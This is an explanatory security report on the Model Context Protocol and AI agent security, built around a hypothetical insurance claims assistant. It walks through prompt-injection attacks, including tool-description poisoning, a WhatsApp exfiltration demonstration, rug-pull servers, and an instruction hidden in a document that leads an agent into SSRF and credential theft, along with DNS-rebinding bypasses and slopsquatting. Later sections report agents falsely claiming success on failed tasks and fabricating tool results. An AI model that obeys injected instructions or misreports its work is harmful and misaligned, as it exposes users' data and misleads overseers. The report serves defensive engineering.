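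That result is reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it would have missed instructions in unusual wording. An attacker with a remote server can also publish harmless code and run different code on the server. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The two studies used different scanners and collections of servers, so the difference between their results doesn't show that the problem has disappeared.

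### How one server can influence another

Separate connections stop one server from reading another's messages directly. But the host places all the tool descriptions in one context window, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another.

The NSA describes an attack on WhatsApp demonstrated by researchers at the security company Invariant Labs. The user's application was connected to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description made the application retrieve private messages through the WhatsApp server and expose them, without telling the user or asking for approval. The requests to the WhatsApp server came from a client that had permission to make them.

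In the claims assistant, the weather service's description could likewise contain an instruction to copy every email to an extra address. The attack would work even if the model never called the weather service. A rule that lets the email tool send only to the claimant's address would stop it, as would keeping the description away from the model that handles the claim. An ordinary program could send the date and postcode to the weather service, check that the reply is a number and give only that number to the model. The NSA similarly recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. But using a separate program means somebody has to decide in advance when the assistant needs the weather, which takes away some of the flexibility that made MCP attractive.

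Tool names can cause a simpler kind of interference. The specification recommends that names be unique within a server, but two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. If the host calls the wrong one, it may send a search for a claimant's medical history to the weather supplier. The NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to make some host programs load the attackers' code instead of the intended tool.

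The host can avoid this by adding a prefix to each tool's name, so that the model sees `claims.search` and `weather.search`. The host should choose the prefixes itself, because servers report their own names and nothing prevents the weather service from also calling itself "claims".

### Servers that change after approval

The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration gave a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use, a tactic often called a rug pull. The protocol has a notification for changes to the list of tools, but the client has to ask for it, and a hostile server can withhold it.

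The NSA finds the same weakness in approval more generally. Many applications ask the user before connecting a server to an account or carrying out an action. But once the user has approved the server, it can often gain new abilities or access to more data without another request for consent, and the user may not learn about the change.

Kraishan measured how often servers in the registry change. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and many were probably routine edits.

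The most worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registered name but moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of them were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish such a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that already use the server. Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done on the day of installation may be out of date by that evening.

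Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's scan. This may only mean that careless developers both change things without notice and write insecure code. The findings are also unreliable, since a manual check of 294 found that only 56% were real. More importantly, the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census could count changes to a server's public listing but not to the descriptions that models read.

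An operator can detect those changes by pinning each tool. When someone approves a tool, the orchestrating program saves a fingerprint of its name, description and schema. It compares the fingerprint with each new list and blocks any changed tool until someone reviews it. This is manageable for the few servers the claims assistant uses. Kraishan also recommends pinning the host address and the fingerprint of any software package.

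Pinning can't detect when a remote server changes what a tool does but keeps its definition the same. The weather supplier could start selling the postcodes it receives without changing the tool's description. The operator can limit that harm only by controlling what data the service receives.

### Access control on real servers

The NSA's guidance also criticises how MCP handles identity. The protocol leaves developers to decide whether to link a session to a user, and many leave out authentication. Those who include it often don't distinguish permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. MCP had no way for a client and server to exchange permissions based on a user's role. If A's junior adjusters may read bank details but not change them, the claims server has to enforce that restriction itself.

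GitHub's MCP server shows the risk of broad permissions. According to the NSA, users gave its tools access to all their repositories, public and private. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy confidential material from a private repository into a public one without the user's knowledge. Permission to read one repository and write to another would have been enough for most tasks.

The NSA wrote about the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July version tightens the rules for access tokens and lets a server show each caller only the tools that caller is allowed to use, but it still permits servers without authentication.

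Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested the security of MCP servers on the public internet. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July, Padilla collected possible server addresses from 11 sources, including code repositories, certificate records and internet scanners. A program then tried MCP's opening handshake with each address. This confirmed 640 servers, of which 414 went through automated security tests.

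Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard for issuing limited access tokens. Some of these 380 still restricted access by requiring an API key or a fixed password-like token. In the third round, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call tools without a credential, which is a lot for programs that may control databases and files.

Padilla also reported 68 flaws confirmed by a manual check. One server, which searched a collection of documents, inserted the search text directly into a database command, the same mistake as the careless version of insurer A's web form. Another inserted a user's text into its own system prompt, so the user could rewrite the instructions. Other results are less certain. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, based on their names, descriptions and arguments, to run operating system commands without requiring a credential. Automated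 tests flagged tool poisoning on 47 servers, about 11%, but Padilla did not measure how many of these warnings were false.

The sample is not representative of MCP servers as a whole. The count of 640 includes only servers that completed the handshake with an unknown client, which excludes many that demand credentials at once. The testing stage dropped others that rejected its requests, so the most secure servers were the least likely to appear in the results. Padilla's scan also could not reach local servers or those inside company networks. Another scan had estimated that more than 21,000 MCP addresses were reachable in May, about 33 times the number that Padilla confirmed.

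Many of the tested servers may also have been experiments. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. The study shows that an attacker could find hundreds of reachable servers and break into some of them without much difficulty. Insurer A can't use it to estimate how likely a supplier's commercial service is to have the same flaws, and the tests ended before the July specification came out.

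Kraishan scanned source code and reported a lower estimate for a related problem. In that scan, 9.57% of servers had settings that might expose them to the network without authentication, or about 6.8% after correcting for false alarms. The two rates measure different things because code in a registry may never run on a public server, whereas Padilla tested only servers that were already running publicly.

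### The dispute over local commands

A client that uses stdio starts a program by running a command from its configuration, with the client's own privileges. If an attacker can alter the configuration, the client will run the attacker's command instead. The attacker could do this through a web form for adding servers, a one-click installation link or a coding agent that edits its own settings after reading a malicious file.

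OX Security, a software security company, calls this a design flaw in MCP, while Anthropic calls it expected behaviour. They disagree mainly about who should prevent the attack.

The stdio transport is designed to start a local program, which supports Anthropic's position. Code editors and build tools also run commands from configuration files, and their users have to protect those files. The project's security guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" and makes the application responsible for using it safely. An application that offers one-click installation must show the complete command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's approval before running it. The guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

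The case for calling it a design flaw is that every developer has to build these protections separately, and some will forget. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible, so the same risk exists in a great many applications. Even MCP Inspector, the project's own tool for testing servers, had a flaw that let attackers run code remotely because it accepted unverified input. Its developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in version 0.14.1. This partly supports both sides, because the developers could fix the application without changing the protocol, but people close to the protocol had made the mistake.

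Safer defaults in the shared software libraries would help whichever description is right. For example, a library could refuse to start any program that the application's developer hadn't listed. This would inconvenience people who install new tools every day, but it would hardly inconvenience the claims assistant's operator. The operator knows which local servers the assistant needs, so it can set their commands at deployment and prevent adjusters, suppliers and the model from changing them.

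## API gateways, credentials and requests into the internal network

An MCP server can check a caller's permissions only if it can identify the caller. In the claims assistant, the API gateway identifies the adjuster by verifying their login token. The request then goes through the orchestrating program and the model before it reaches any tool, and the tool may receive a credential that identifies neither the adjuster nor the insurer.

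### What a gateway does with a request

When the adjuster asks about the burst pipe, the gateway takes five steps:

1. It authenticates the adjuster by checking the signature and expiry time of the login token.
2. It authorises the request by checking that this adjuster's role may use the assistant.
3. It applies limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or a monthly budget for the model.
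4. It routes the request to a running copy of the orchestrating program.
5. It filters out malformed or oversized requests, and may scan the text for things like card numbers.

The operator can put a second gateway between the orchestrating program and the MCP servers. The July 2026 specification makes this easier because clients must now repeat the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read without opening the message. A gateway could then stop junior adjusters from calling the email tool. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise a caller could put a harmless tool's name in the header and run a different tool. Clients can also copy chosen arguments into headers, so the gateway could compare an email's recipient with the claimant's address.

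These checks don't show whether the adjuster asked for the call. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the plumber's estimate makes the model look up a neighbour's claim, also at insurer A. The token is valid, the adjuster is allowed to open that claim, and one extra lookup is far below any limit. The model could have sent an identical call if the adjuster had asked to compare the neighbour's claim with this one because both leaks were in the same building, so a gateway that receives only the call can't allow one and refuse the other. A limit of twenty claims an hour would stop an attacker from collecting hundreds of files, but it wouldn't prevent this single lookup.

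Gateways can also fail at checks they are able to perform. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for language models and tools. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that when LiteLLM's MCP endpoint failed to validate a key, a fallback created an empty identity and let the request continue. Anyone with an invented token could list and call every tool the gateway offered. CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, and version 1.84.0 fixes it. On the same day, CISA added a flaw in Kestra, a workflow automation program. Kestra's filter exempted one public page from authentication but checked only the end of the address, so any other address with that ending also skipped authentication.

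A gateway should refuse a request whenever a check fails or can't finish. The servers behind it should also verify the token, so that one mistake at the gateway doesn't expose every tool.

### Three ways to identify the adjuster to a tool

An access token is usually a short signed document. For a lookup in the claims database, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.operator.example",
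  "sub": "adjuster-17",
  "tenant": "insurer-A",
  "act": {"sub": "claims-assistant"},
  "aud": "https://claims.operator.example/mcp",
  "scope": "claims:read",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorisation server, the program that creates and signs tokens. The subject (`sub`) is the adjuster, and `act` identifies the assistant acting on the adjuster's behalf. The audience (`aud`) is the only server that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permitted actions. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, so this token lasts five minutes. The operator added `tenant` to separate the two insurers.

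The claims assistant currently uses none of this beyond the gateway, because its tools receive a shared service credential. The operator could instead pass on the adjuster's login token or exchange it for a narrow token like the one above.

| Choice | What the claims server learns | Confused-deputy failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant is calling | A request or document from A makes the assistant fetch B's claims |
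| Adjuster's token passed onward | The adjuster's identity, but not the assistant's part in the call | A tool that receives the token uses it at another service |
| Exchanged token | The adjuster, the assistant, the intended server and the permitted action | An injected instruction uses permissions that the adjuster really has |

*Otto Support*, an article on MCP by the security company Bishop Fox, presents both a service credential and token exchange as acceptable ways for a server to call another service. A service credential is good enough for a weather service that returns the same temperatures to every caller. It is a poor choice for a claims database, because the credential doesn't identify the insurer whose rows the database should return.

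Passing the adjuster's token onward identifies the user to every tool. However, every tool must then accept a token issued for the gateway, so none of them can require its own address in `aud`. If the weather supplier received the adjuster's token, it could present it to the claims server and read A's files. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore prohibits MCP servers from passing on a token they received from a client. A server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

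In the exchange, the orchestrating program sends the adjuster's token and its own credential to the authorisation server and asks for permission to read from the claims server. The authorisation server checks that the assistant may act for this adjuster and issues the five-minute token. A supplier that stole this token could use it only at the claims server and only until it expired. The exchange adds a request before many tool calls and makes the authorisation server part of the trusted computing base.

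Even the exchanged token lets the injected instruction open the neighbour's claim, because the adjuster is allowed to read it. The operator could narrow the token further by adding the number of the claim the adjuster had open in the browser before the model read any document. The claims server would then refuse requests for the neighbour's file. This works well for most of an adjuster's requests, but a request to compare two leaks would need a second approval.

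Servers also have to check a token's audience, and the official software hasn't always made them do so. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports five security notices that the MCP project published on 20 October for its TypeScript library. One of them, CVE-2026-111771, let servers accept tokens issued for another service. To fix it, developers have to install the new version and also change a setting. Another, CVE-2026-111770, could send one client's responses to a different client. In the claims assistant, this might give B's adjuster a record that A had requested with a valid token.

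### The July 2026 authorisation rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the relevant chapter of the specification, uses OAuth to get a token to the client. If an adjuster connects the assistant to the repair-booking server, the process runs as follows:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and gives the address of a document that names its authorisation server.
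2. The client reads the authorisation server's description of itself and records its identifier, the issuer.
3. The client sends the adjuster's browser to the authorisation server, along with the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
4. The adjuster logs in and approves. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code and, ideally, the issuer's identifier.
5. The client compares this identifier with the one it recorded. If they match exactly, it exchanges the code for a token.
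6. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that it is the token's intended audience.

The comparison in step 5 is new and prevents a mix-up attack, in which a client sends a code from a legitimate authorisation server to a malicious one. Suppose the weather supplier runs a malicious authorisation server. When the adjuster connects to the weather service, that server redirects the browser to the booking service's authorisation server, which issues a genuine code. Without the comparison, the client would treat the code as the weather supplier's and send it there, along with the one-time secret meant to protect it. The supplier could then try to redeem the code for access to A's bookings.

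The comparison shows that the code came from the booking service's issuer instead of the expected weather supplier's issuer, so the client stops. The project considers the attack more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically deals with many servers.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed requiring clients to make the comparison but only recommending that authorisation servers send the identifier. The final rules keep this division. If a server announces that it sends the identifier but omits it, the client must reject the response. If a server neither announces nor sends the identifier, the client proceeds as before, so a connection to an older authorisation server may have no protection. The project expects to require the identifier in a later version.

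The July version also prohibits a client from reusing its registered credentials with a different authorisation server, and discourages Dynamic Client Registration, which lets clients register automatically. Clients should instead identify themselves with a web address where they publish a description.

Automatic registration made one confused-deputy attack easier. Some MCP servers act as proxies for an outside service, such as a calendar, and use one fixed identity with that service for all their clients. Once a user approves that identity, the calendar service may store the approval in a cookie and not request it again. An attacker could register a malicious client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opened it, the calendar service would accept the stored approval, and the attacker's client could receive an authorisation code without the user's consent. These proxies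 must now obtain the user's consent themselves for each automatically registered client.

The rules also let permissions grow as work proceeds. If the assistant's token only allows it to read bookings and the model tries to change one, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the client then requests a new token. The assistant can therefore start each session with very little authority. But clients should request their earlier permissions again along with the new one, so each new token is broader than the last. The operator can counter this by starting every claim with a fresh token.

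All of this applies only to servers that implement authorisation, which remains optional in MCP. Servers that run locally over stdio are meant to take credentials from their environment instead. Software can also implement the new procedure incorrectly. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python library that let a malicious server redirect the exchange and steal credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it.

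### From a web address to the cloud's credentials

Tokens control who may call a tool, but not which addresses the tool then contacts. This matters for the claims assistant's web-page tool because the model supplies the address. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker can't reach directly.

The most valuable of these addresses usually belongs to the cloud's metadata service. A program on a rented machine can get temporary credentials and information about the machine from this service, so developers don't have to store passwords in their code. The service is reachable only from the machine itself, and its design relies on that as evidence that a request is legitimate.

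An attack through the plumber's estimate would go like this:

1. The estimate contains a link that supposedly leads to a price list, and the model asks the web-page tool to open it.
2. The tool's server looks up the name in the link and gets a numerical address, which is the metadata service's.
3. The server sends the request from inside the operator's network, where the firewall doesn't interfere.
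4. The metadata service returns credentials for the machine's role in the cloud.
5. The server returns them to the orchestrating program as the content of a web page, and they enter the context window.
6. A further injected instruction makes the model send them out, for example in another link.

Whoever receives the credentials can use them until they expire. If the machine's role can read all of the operator's object storage, they can read both insurers' files without going through the gateway.

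Bishop Fox describes this weakness in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents to plain text. Researchers found in January 2026 that the server accepted any address, so it could read local files and, on an Amazon machine, return the machine's credentials. Because the server has no authentication, the recommended remedy was to let only programs on the same machine connect to it. This blocks outside connections, but an agent on that machine could still misuse the server by following an injected instruction. Other servers can be exploited without an agent. CloudSEK examined one that let anyone list its tools without logging in, including a tool that downloaded audio from any address.

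An attacker can get around a simple block on the metadata service's address with a redirect, in which an innocent-looking site answers the server's first request by sending it on to the blocked address. A subtler method is DNS rebinding. The attacker controls the records that translate a site's name into a numerical address, and returns a harmless address when the server checks the name, then an internal one when it connects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* concerns an MCP gateway with this gap. A comment in the gateway's source code acknowledged that the HTTP client would look up the name again after the check.

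A reliable check has to look up the hostname once, reject private and internal addresses, connect to the same IP address it checked, and repeat these steps for every redirect. The MCP server for Atlassian's workplace software, with over 4 million downloads, let anyone on the same network choose where it sent requests. Version 0.17.0 added a check, but OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) describes how DNS rebinding bypassed it. Version 0.22.0 closed that gap.

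The operator shouldn't rely on the tool's code alone. It can run the web-page tool in a network with no route to the metadata service or the claims database, so that a request the code fails to block still can't reach them. The large cloud providers can also make the metadata service require a special header or a session token, which a tool that only opens links usually can't supply. The machine that fetches web pages also doesn't need a role that can read claimants' files.

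### Five fixes and a dispute about the cause

According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), five organisations have fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported them.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the user's input but then followed redirects without checking where they led, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026). Google rated the severity 8.0 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and the fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against rebinding.

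JPMorgan Chase had a documentation server with two tools for fetching pages, one limited to approved sites and the other unrestricted. Weaviate, which makes a vector database, had to restrict a setting in its Google module to Google's own addresses. The server for France's open-data platform, run by the government's digital directorate DINUM, fetched addresses supplied by data providers. The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia fixed a flaw of the same type. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

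In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. Mohiuddin gave the reasoning in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, points out that a server trusts the host to have vetted a tool's arguments. The host in turn assumes that the server has checked them, but the arguments come from a model, and anyone whose text the model reads can influence them.

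The draft weakens its case by stating that MCP has no mandatory security requirements, which the token rules above contradict. However, those rules cover only logins and tokens, not the addresses that a tool may fetch. MCP's login procedure itself requires similar fetches. In step 1 above, the client opens an address supplied by the server, and *MCP Security Research* (felixbillieres) found that the official Python and TypeScript libraries did so without checking the address. A malicious server could use this to send the client's requests into the client's own network.

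Bishop Fox takes the opposite view and calls these flaws "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Web developers have known for years that a server must check an address before fetching it, but the developers of MCP servers forgot. JPMorgan's case supports this view. The team used an approved list on one tool, so it knew the remedy, and the protocol did not require the second tool to accept every address. The Amazon project from which JPMorgan copied the component had never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

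The five fixes don't show which explanation is right. SSRF was common in ordinary web applications written by unconnected teams, so either way we would expect to find it in five unconnected MCP servers, especially when one researcher was looking for it. Comparing MCP servers with other programs that fetch addresses would provide better evidence. Bishop Fox also concedes part of the argument when it describes such flaws as "natural byproducts of how these systems are built".

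Mohiuddin has a stronger argument about who can exploit the missing check. In an older web application, the attacker usually had to send the address to the server, but in the claims assistant, a plumber with no account can put it in an estimate. That is a good reason to build the check into the shared MCP libraries, where one team can maintain it, even if each case is an ordinary mistake.

### Gateways as stores of keys

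A gateway in front of several model providers needs a key for each of them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* lists central management of keys and costs among the reasons companies use LiteLLM. Because the gateway holds all the keys, an attacker who takes it over may get every key at once.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, on 24 March 2026. The packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched the host for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to a server that looked like LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build system, and that the attacker used stolen credentials to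 publish the packages directly. LiteLLM's source code was unaffected. Its official container image was also unaffected because it pinned the version of each component instead of installing the newest.

A month later, attackers targeted the stored keys through a flaw in how the gateway checked callers' keys. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-42208* that LiteLLM pasted the caller's key directly into a database command while checking whether it was valid, so a stranger could query the database without passing the check. Sysdig, the security company where Clark works, saw the first attempt 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's public advisory database. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold customers' keys, the model providers' keys and the gateway's settings.

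Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a working key, so this case documents an attempted theft. In May, CISA nevertheless listed the flaw as exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*). Version 1.83.7 fixes it with a parameterised query, which insurer A's old web form already used.

The claims assistant's operator can reduce the damage from such an attack. If the gateway stores only the keys for models, and the claims server and email tool get their short-lived tokens from a separate authorisation server, an attacker who stole the gateway's database could run up a large bill but not read claims. A spending cap on each key would limit the bill. Clark also recommends keeping such gateways off the public internet, which is easy when only the orchestrating program needs to reach them.

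### Default permissions of managed AI services

Instead of running its own gateways and servers, an operator can rent a managed AI service, in which the cloud provider runs the models or agents. Each job still needs an identity to read files and write results. If the operator doesn't choose one, the provider often supplies a default identity with enough permissions for almost any job. Someone with permission to start a job may then reach data that their own account can't open. Operators can usually run jobs under an identity with narrower permissions, but they have to create and select it themselves.

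If the claims assistant moved to such a service and kept that kind of default identity, any code in insurer A's jobs could read insurer B's uploads, regardless of the vector database's filters and the claims server's tokens. The operator should create one identity per insurer, give each access only to that insurer's storage, and set a policy that blocks jobs from starting under the default identity.

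## Hallucinated names, arguments and results

Restricting an identity to insurer A's storage limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an adjuster asks the assistant to close a duplicate claim, and the model writes claim number 482913 instead of 482931. The claims server checks that the number has six digits, that the token is valid and that the adjuster may close claims. All three checks pass, so the server closes the wrong claim.

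No attacker took part. The hallucination became a security event because the server had authority to act but could check only the number's form, not whether it was the right number. The same thing can happen with hallucinated package names, web addresses, tool names and reports of finished work. An attacker can also exploit some of these errors.

### Packages that anyone can register

The model sometimes writes programs that need a package, a bundle of published code. Python programs usually install packages from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript programs from npm. If the model invents a package for reading tables in PDFs, the install command normally fails. But anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a first upload. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name and can then run code in the sandbox, which also holds a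 copy of the plumber's estimate.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent software packages. They tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones, on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and on tasks a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples and recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. OpenAI's models averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

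An attacker needs invented names that a model will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeatedly asking a model ordinary programming questions.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed. The best result was still no better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Outsiders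 can't register all 104, because PyPI prohibits some names and four of the npm names use a prefix reserved for an organisation.

These models are no longer the strongest available, and they answered without looking anything up. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), searching a list of real packages first cut the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on valid answers and reduced its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of coding problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

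Churilov also found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware. The security company Aikido thinks slopsquatting is already happening, because it sees malware whose names fit the pattern. That is suggestive, but a matching name doesn't show that the attacker got it from a model.

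### What ten missing packages cost

Suppose the claims assistant runs 2,000 install commands a year and 0.5% of them name a missing package. The expected number of such commands is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 a year. If nobody has registered those names, the operator gets ten error messages.

If strangers own 1% of invented names, as in Churilov's data, the expected number of installations from strangers is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. This figure includes installations from owners who mean no harm, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names.

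The expected number of installations that fetch a stranger's code is the same whether the model invents ten names or repeats one ten times. With ten unrelated names, each with a 1% chance of belonging to a stranger, the chance that a stranger owns at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With one repeated name, the chance is 1%, but all ten installations would fetch the stranger's code. Attackers would also gain most by registering the names that models repeat most. Churilov found no sign of this yet, since only one of the 104 shared names had a new owner, but so few names could reveal only a large effect.

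The obvious check is to confirm that a package exists in the registry before installing it. This catches the ten harmless errors but misses the dangerous one, because the attacker has registered that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a test of coding models that run on a user's own machine, in which a classifier raised 179 flags for hallucinated packages, some of them for the same name. Half of the flags were for names that existed on PyPI, so the check would have let them through. The classifier flagged those names because their registry entries looked suspicious, which doesn't prove that any were malicious.

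An approved list works better because an attacker can't add to it by registering a name. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and point out that they need regular updates. That is a serious objection for a programmer who tries new packages every week. But the claims assistant needs perhaps a few dozen packages, so its operator can copy approved versions into a private registry and block access to the public ones.

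Invented web and email addresses carry the same risk. In the earlier example of a made-up address for a claimant's clinic, the email bounces if nobody owns the domain, but if someone has bought it, that person receives the medical report. Checking that the domain accepts mail would again allow the email in the dangerous case, whereas sending only to addresses on file would prevent it in both cases.

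### Identifiers that belong to someone else

Most invented package names are unused, but an invented claim number may well belong to a real person. If claim numbers have six digits and the two insurers have 400,000 claims between them, a random number has a 40% chance of matching a real claim. Long random identifiers reduce that chance to practically zero, so looking up an invented one fails. They don't help if the model copies a real identifier from the wrong document.

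Agents often fail to notice that they have opened the wrong record. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks. In one run of each task, the test program replaced an argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. In pairs where the altered run's calls executed without an error message, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The replacement turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

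Gurram planted these errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often models make them. The models were also fairly old, and the prompt didn't list the tools' parameters, which helps explain why so many answers were wrong even without interference. The result is still a reason not to rely on the agent to catch its own mistake. A panel of three AI judges didn't do much better. It estimated that the replacement had raised the error rate by only 2.5 points, because the judges compared each answer with a description of the task and had no record of the correct values.

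The claims server can catch some wrong identifiers if each one has a type and a tenant. It can then reject a claim number given as a policy number, and return nothing when an adjuster at A looks up one of B's claim numbers, as with the MCP handles described earlier.

This check would not have protected claim 482913, which also belongs to A. The server could require the claimant's surname along with the number and refuse the call if they don't match. As a stronger remedy, the orchestrating program could fill in the number of the claim the adjuster has open, so that the model never writes it. To close a different claim, the adjuster would then have to select it on the screen.

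### Tools and parameters that nobody offered

Models also call tools that aren't on the list they received, or choose an unsuitable tool from it. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured both errors together on about 1,000 requests. Every list contained a correct tool, and they changed how that tool looked. They ran the models with extended reasoning switched off.

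| Model | Original tool | Same tool, new name | New name, description and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 28.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 34.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 39.1% |

The last column also counts calls to the right tool with wrong arguments. Qi and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the models' tendency to use familiar tool names. When they gave six open models a request but no list of tools, and repeated it ten times, the most common tool name appeared in 61 to 78% of the answers on average. A model with a strong tendency of this kind may use the familiar name even when the list contains a different one.

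Five published remedies reduced errors on two small models when the tools kept their original names, but none reduced errors on average across all six versions of the tools that Qi and colleagues tried. Their own method, which directs the model's attention back to the current list of tools, did reduce the average. The operator of the claims assistant should therefore repeat its tests whenever a supplier renames a tool.

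*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested a harder situation, in which the model had no suitable tool. It used 296 tools and requests that only one particular tool could answer, then removed that tool or replaced it with an unsuitable one. The paper argues that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often. Qi and colleagues switched extended reasoning off, so their results can't settle whether this is still true of current models.

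An invented tool name does no harm if the host rejects it. It becomes dangerous if the host instead runs the tool with the closest name, because tools with similar names, such as `delete_draft` and `delete_claim`, can do different things.

Invented parameters can be worse because some servers ignore fields they don't recognise. Suppose the model calls a deletion tool with `dry_run` set to true, which would normally produce a preview, but the tool has no such parameter. A server that ignores the extra field deletes the records. JSON Schema, the format MCP uses to describe arguments, allows unlisted fields unless the schema forbids them. The operator should forbid them for every tool that changes data, so that the server returns an error.

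### False reports of success

An error message helps only if the model reports it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that in customer-service tests where only the agent could use the tools, agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of the tasks they had failed. In a telecom test where the simulated customer could also act, the figure was 3%. No AI judge scored above 0.65 at detecting the false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple program that learned from word frequencies scored 0.83 on the same tests.

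Sometimes the agent reports a result when no tool has run. Gurram found this in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the test program accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with its normal tool interface. An orchestrating program can prevent this problem by running the call and discarding the premature answer.

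Tools can also mislead the model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash requests that only a tool could answer and made the tool return nothing usable. When the response had an error status, the model reported the failure every time under their standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but a redaction mark replaced the value, the model either gave a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it in 45.3% of its answers. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

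That rate fell to 0.87% when one added instruction required the model to state in writing whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the model had needed an acceptable alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. The study used one main model and artificial tools, so the exact rates may not apply to the claims assistant.

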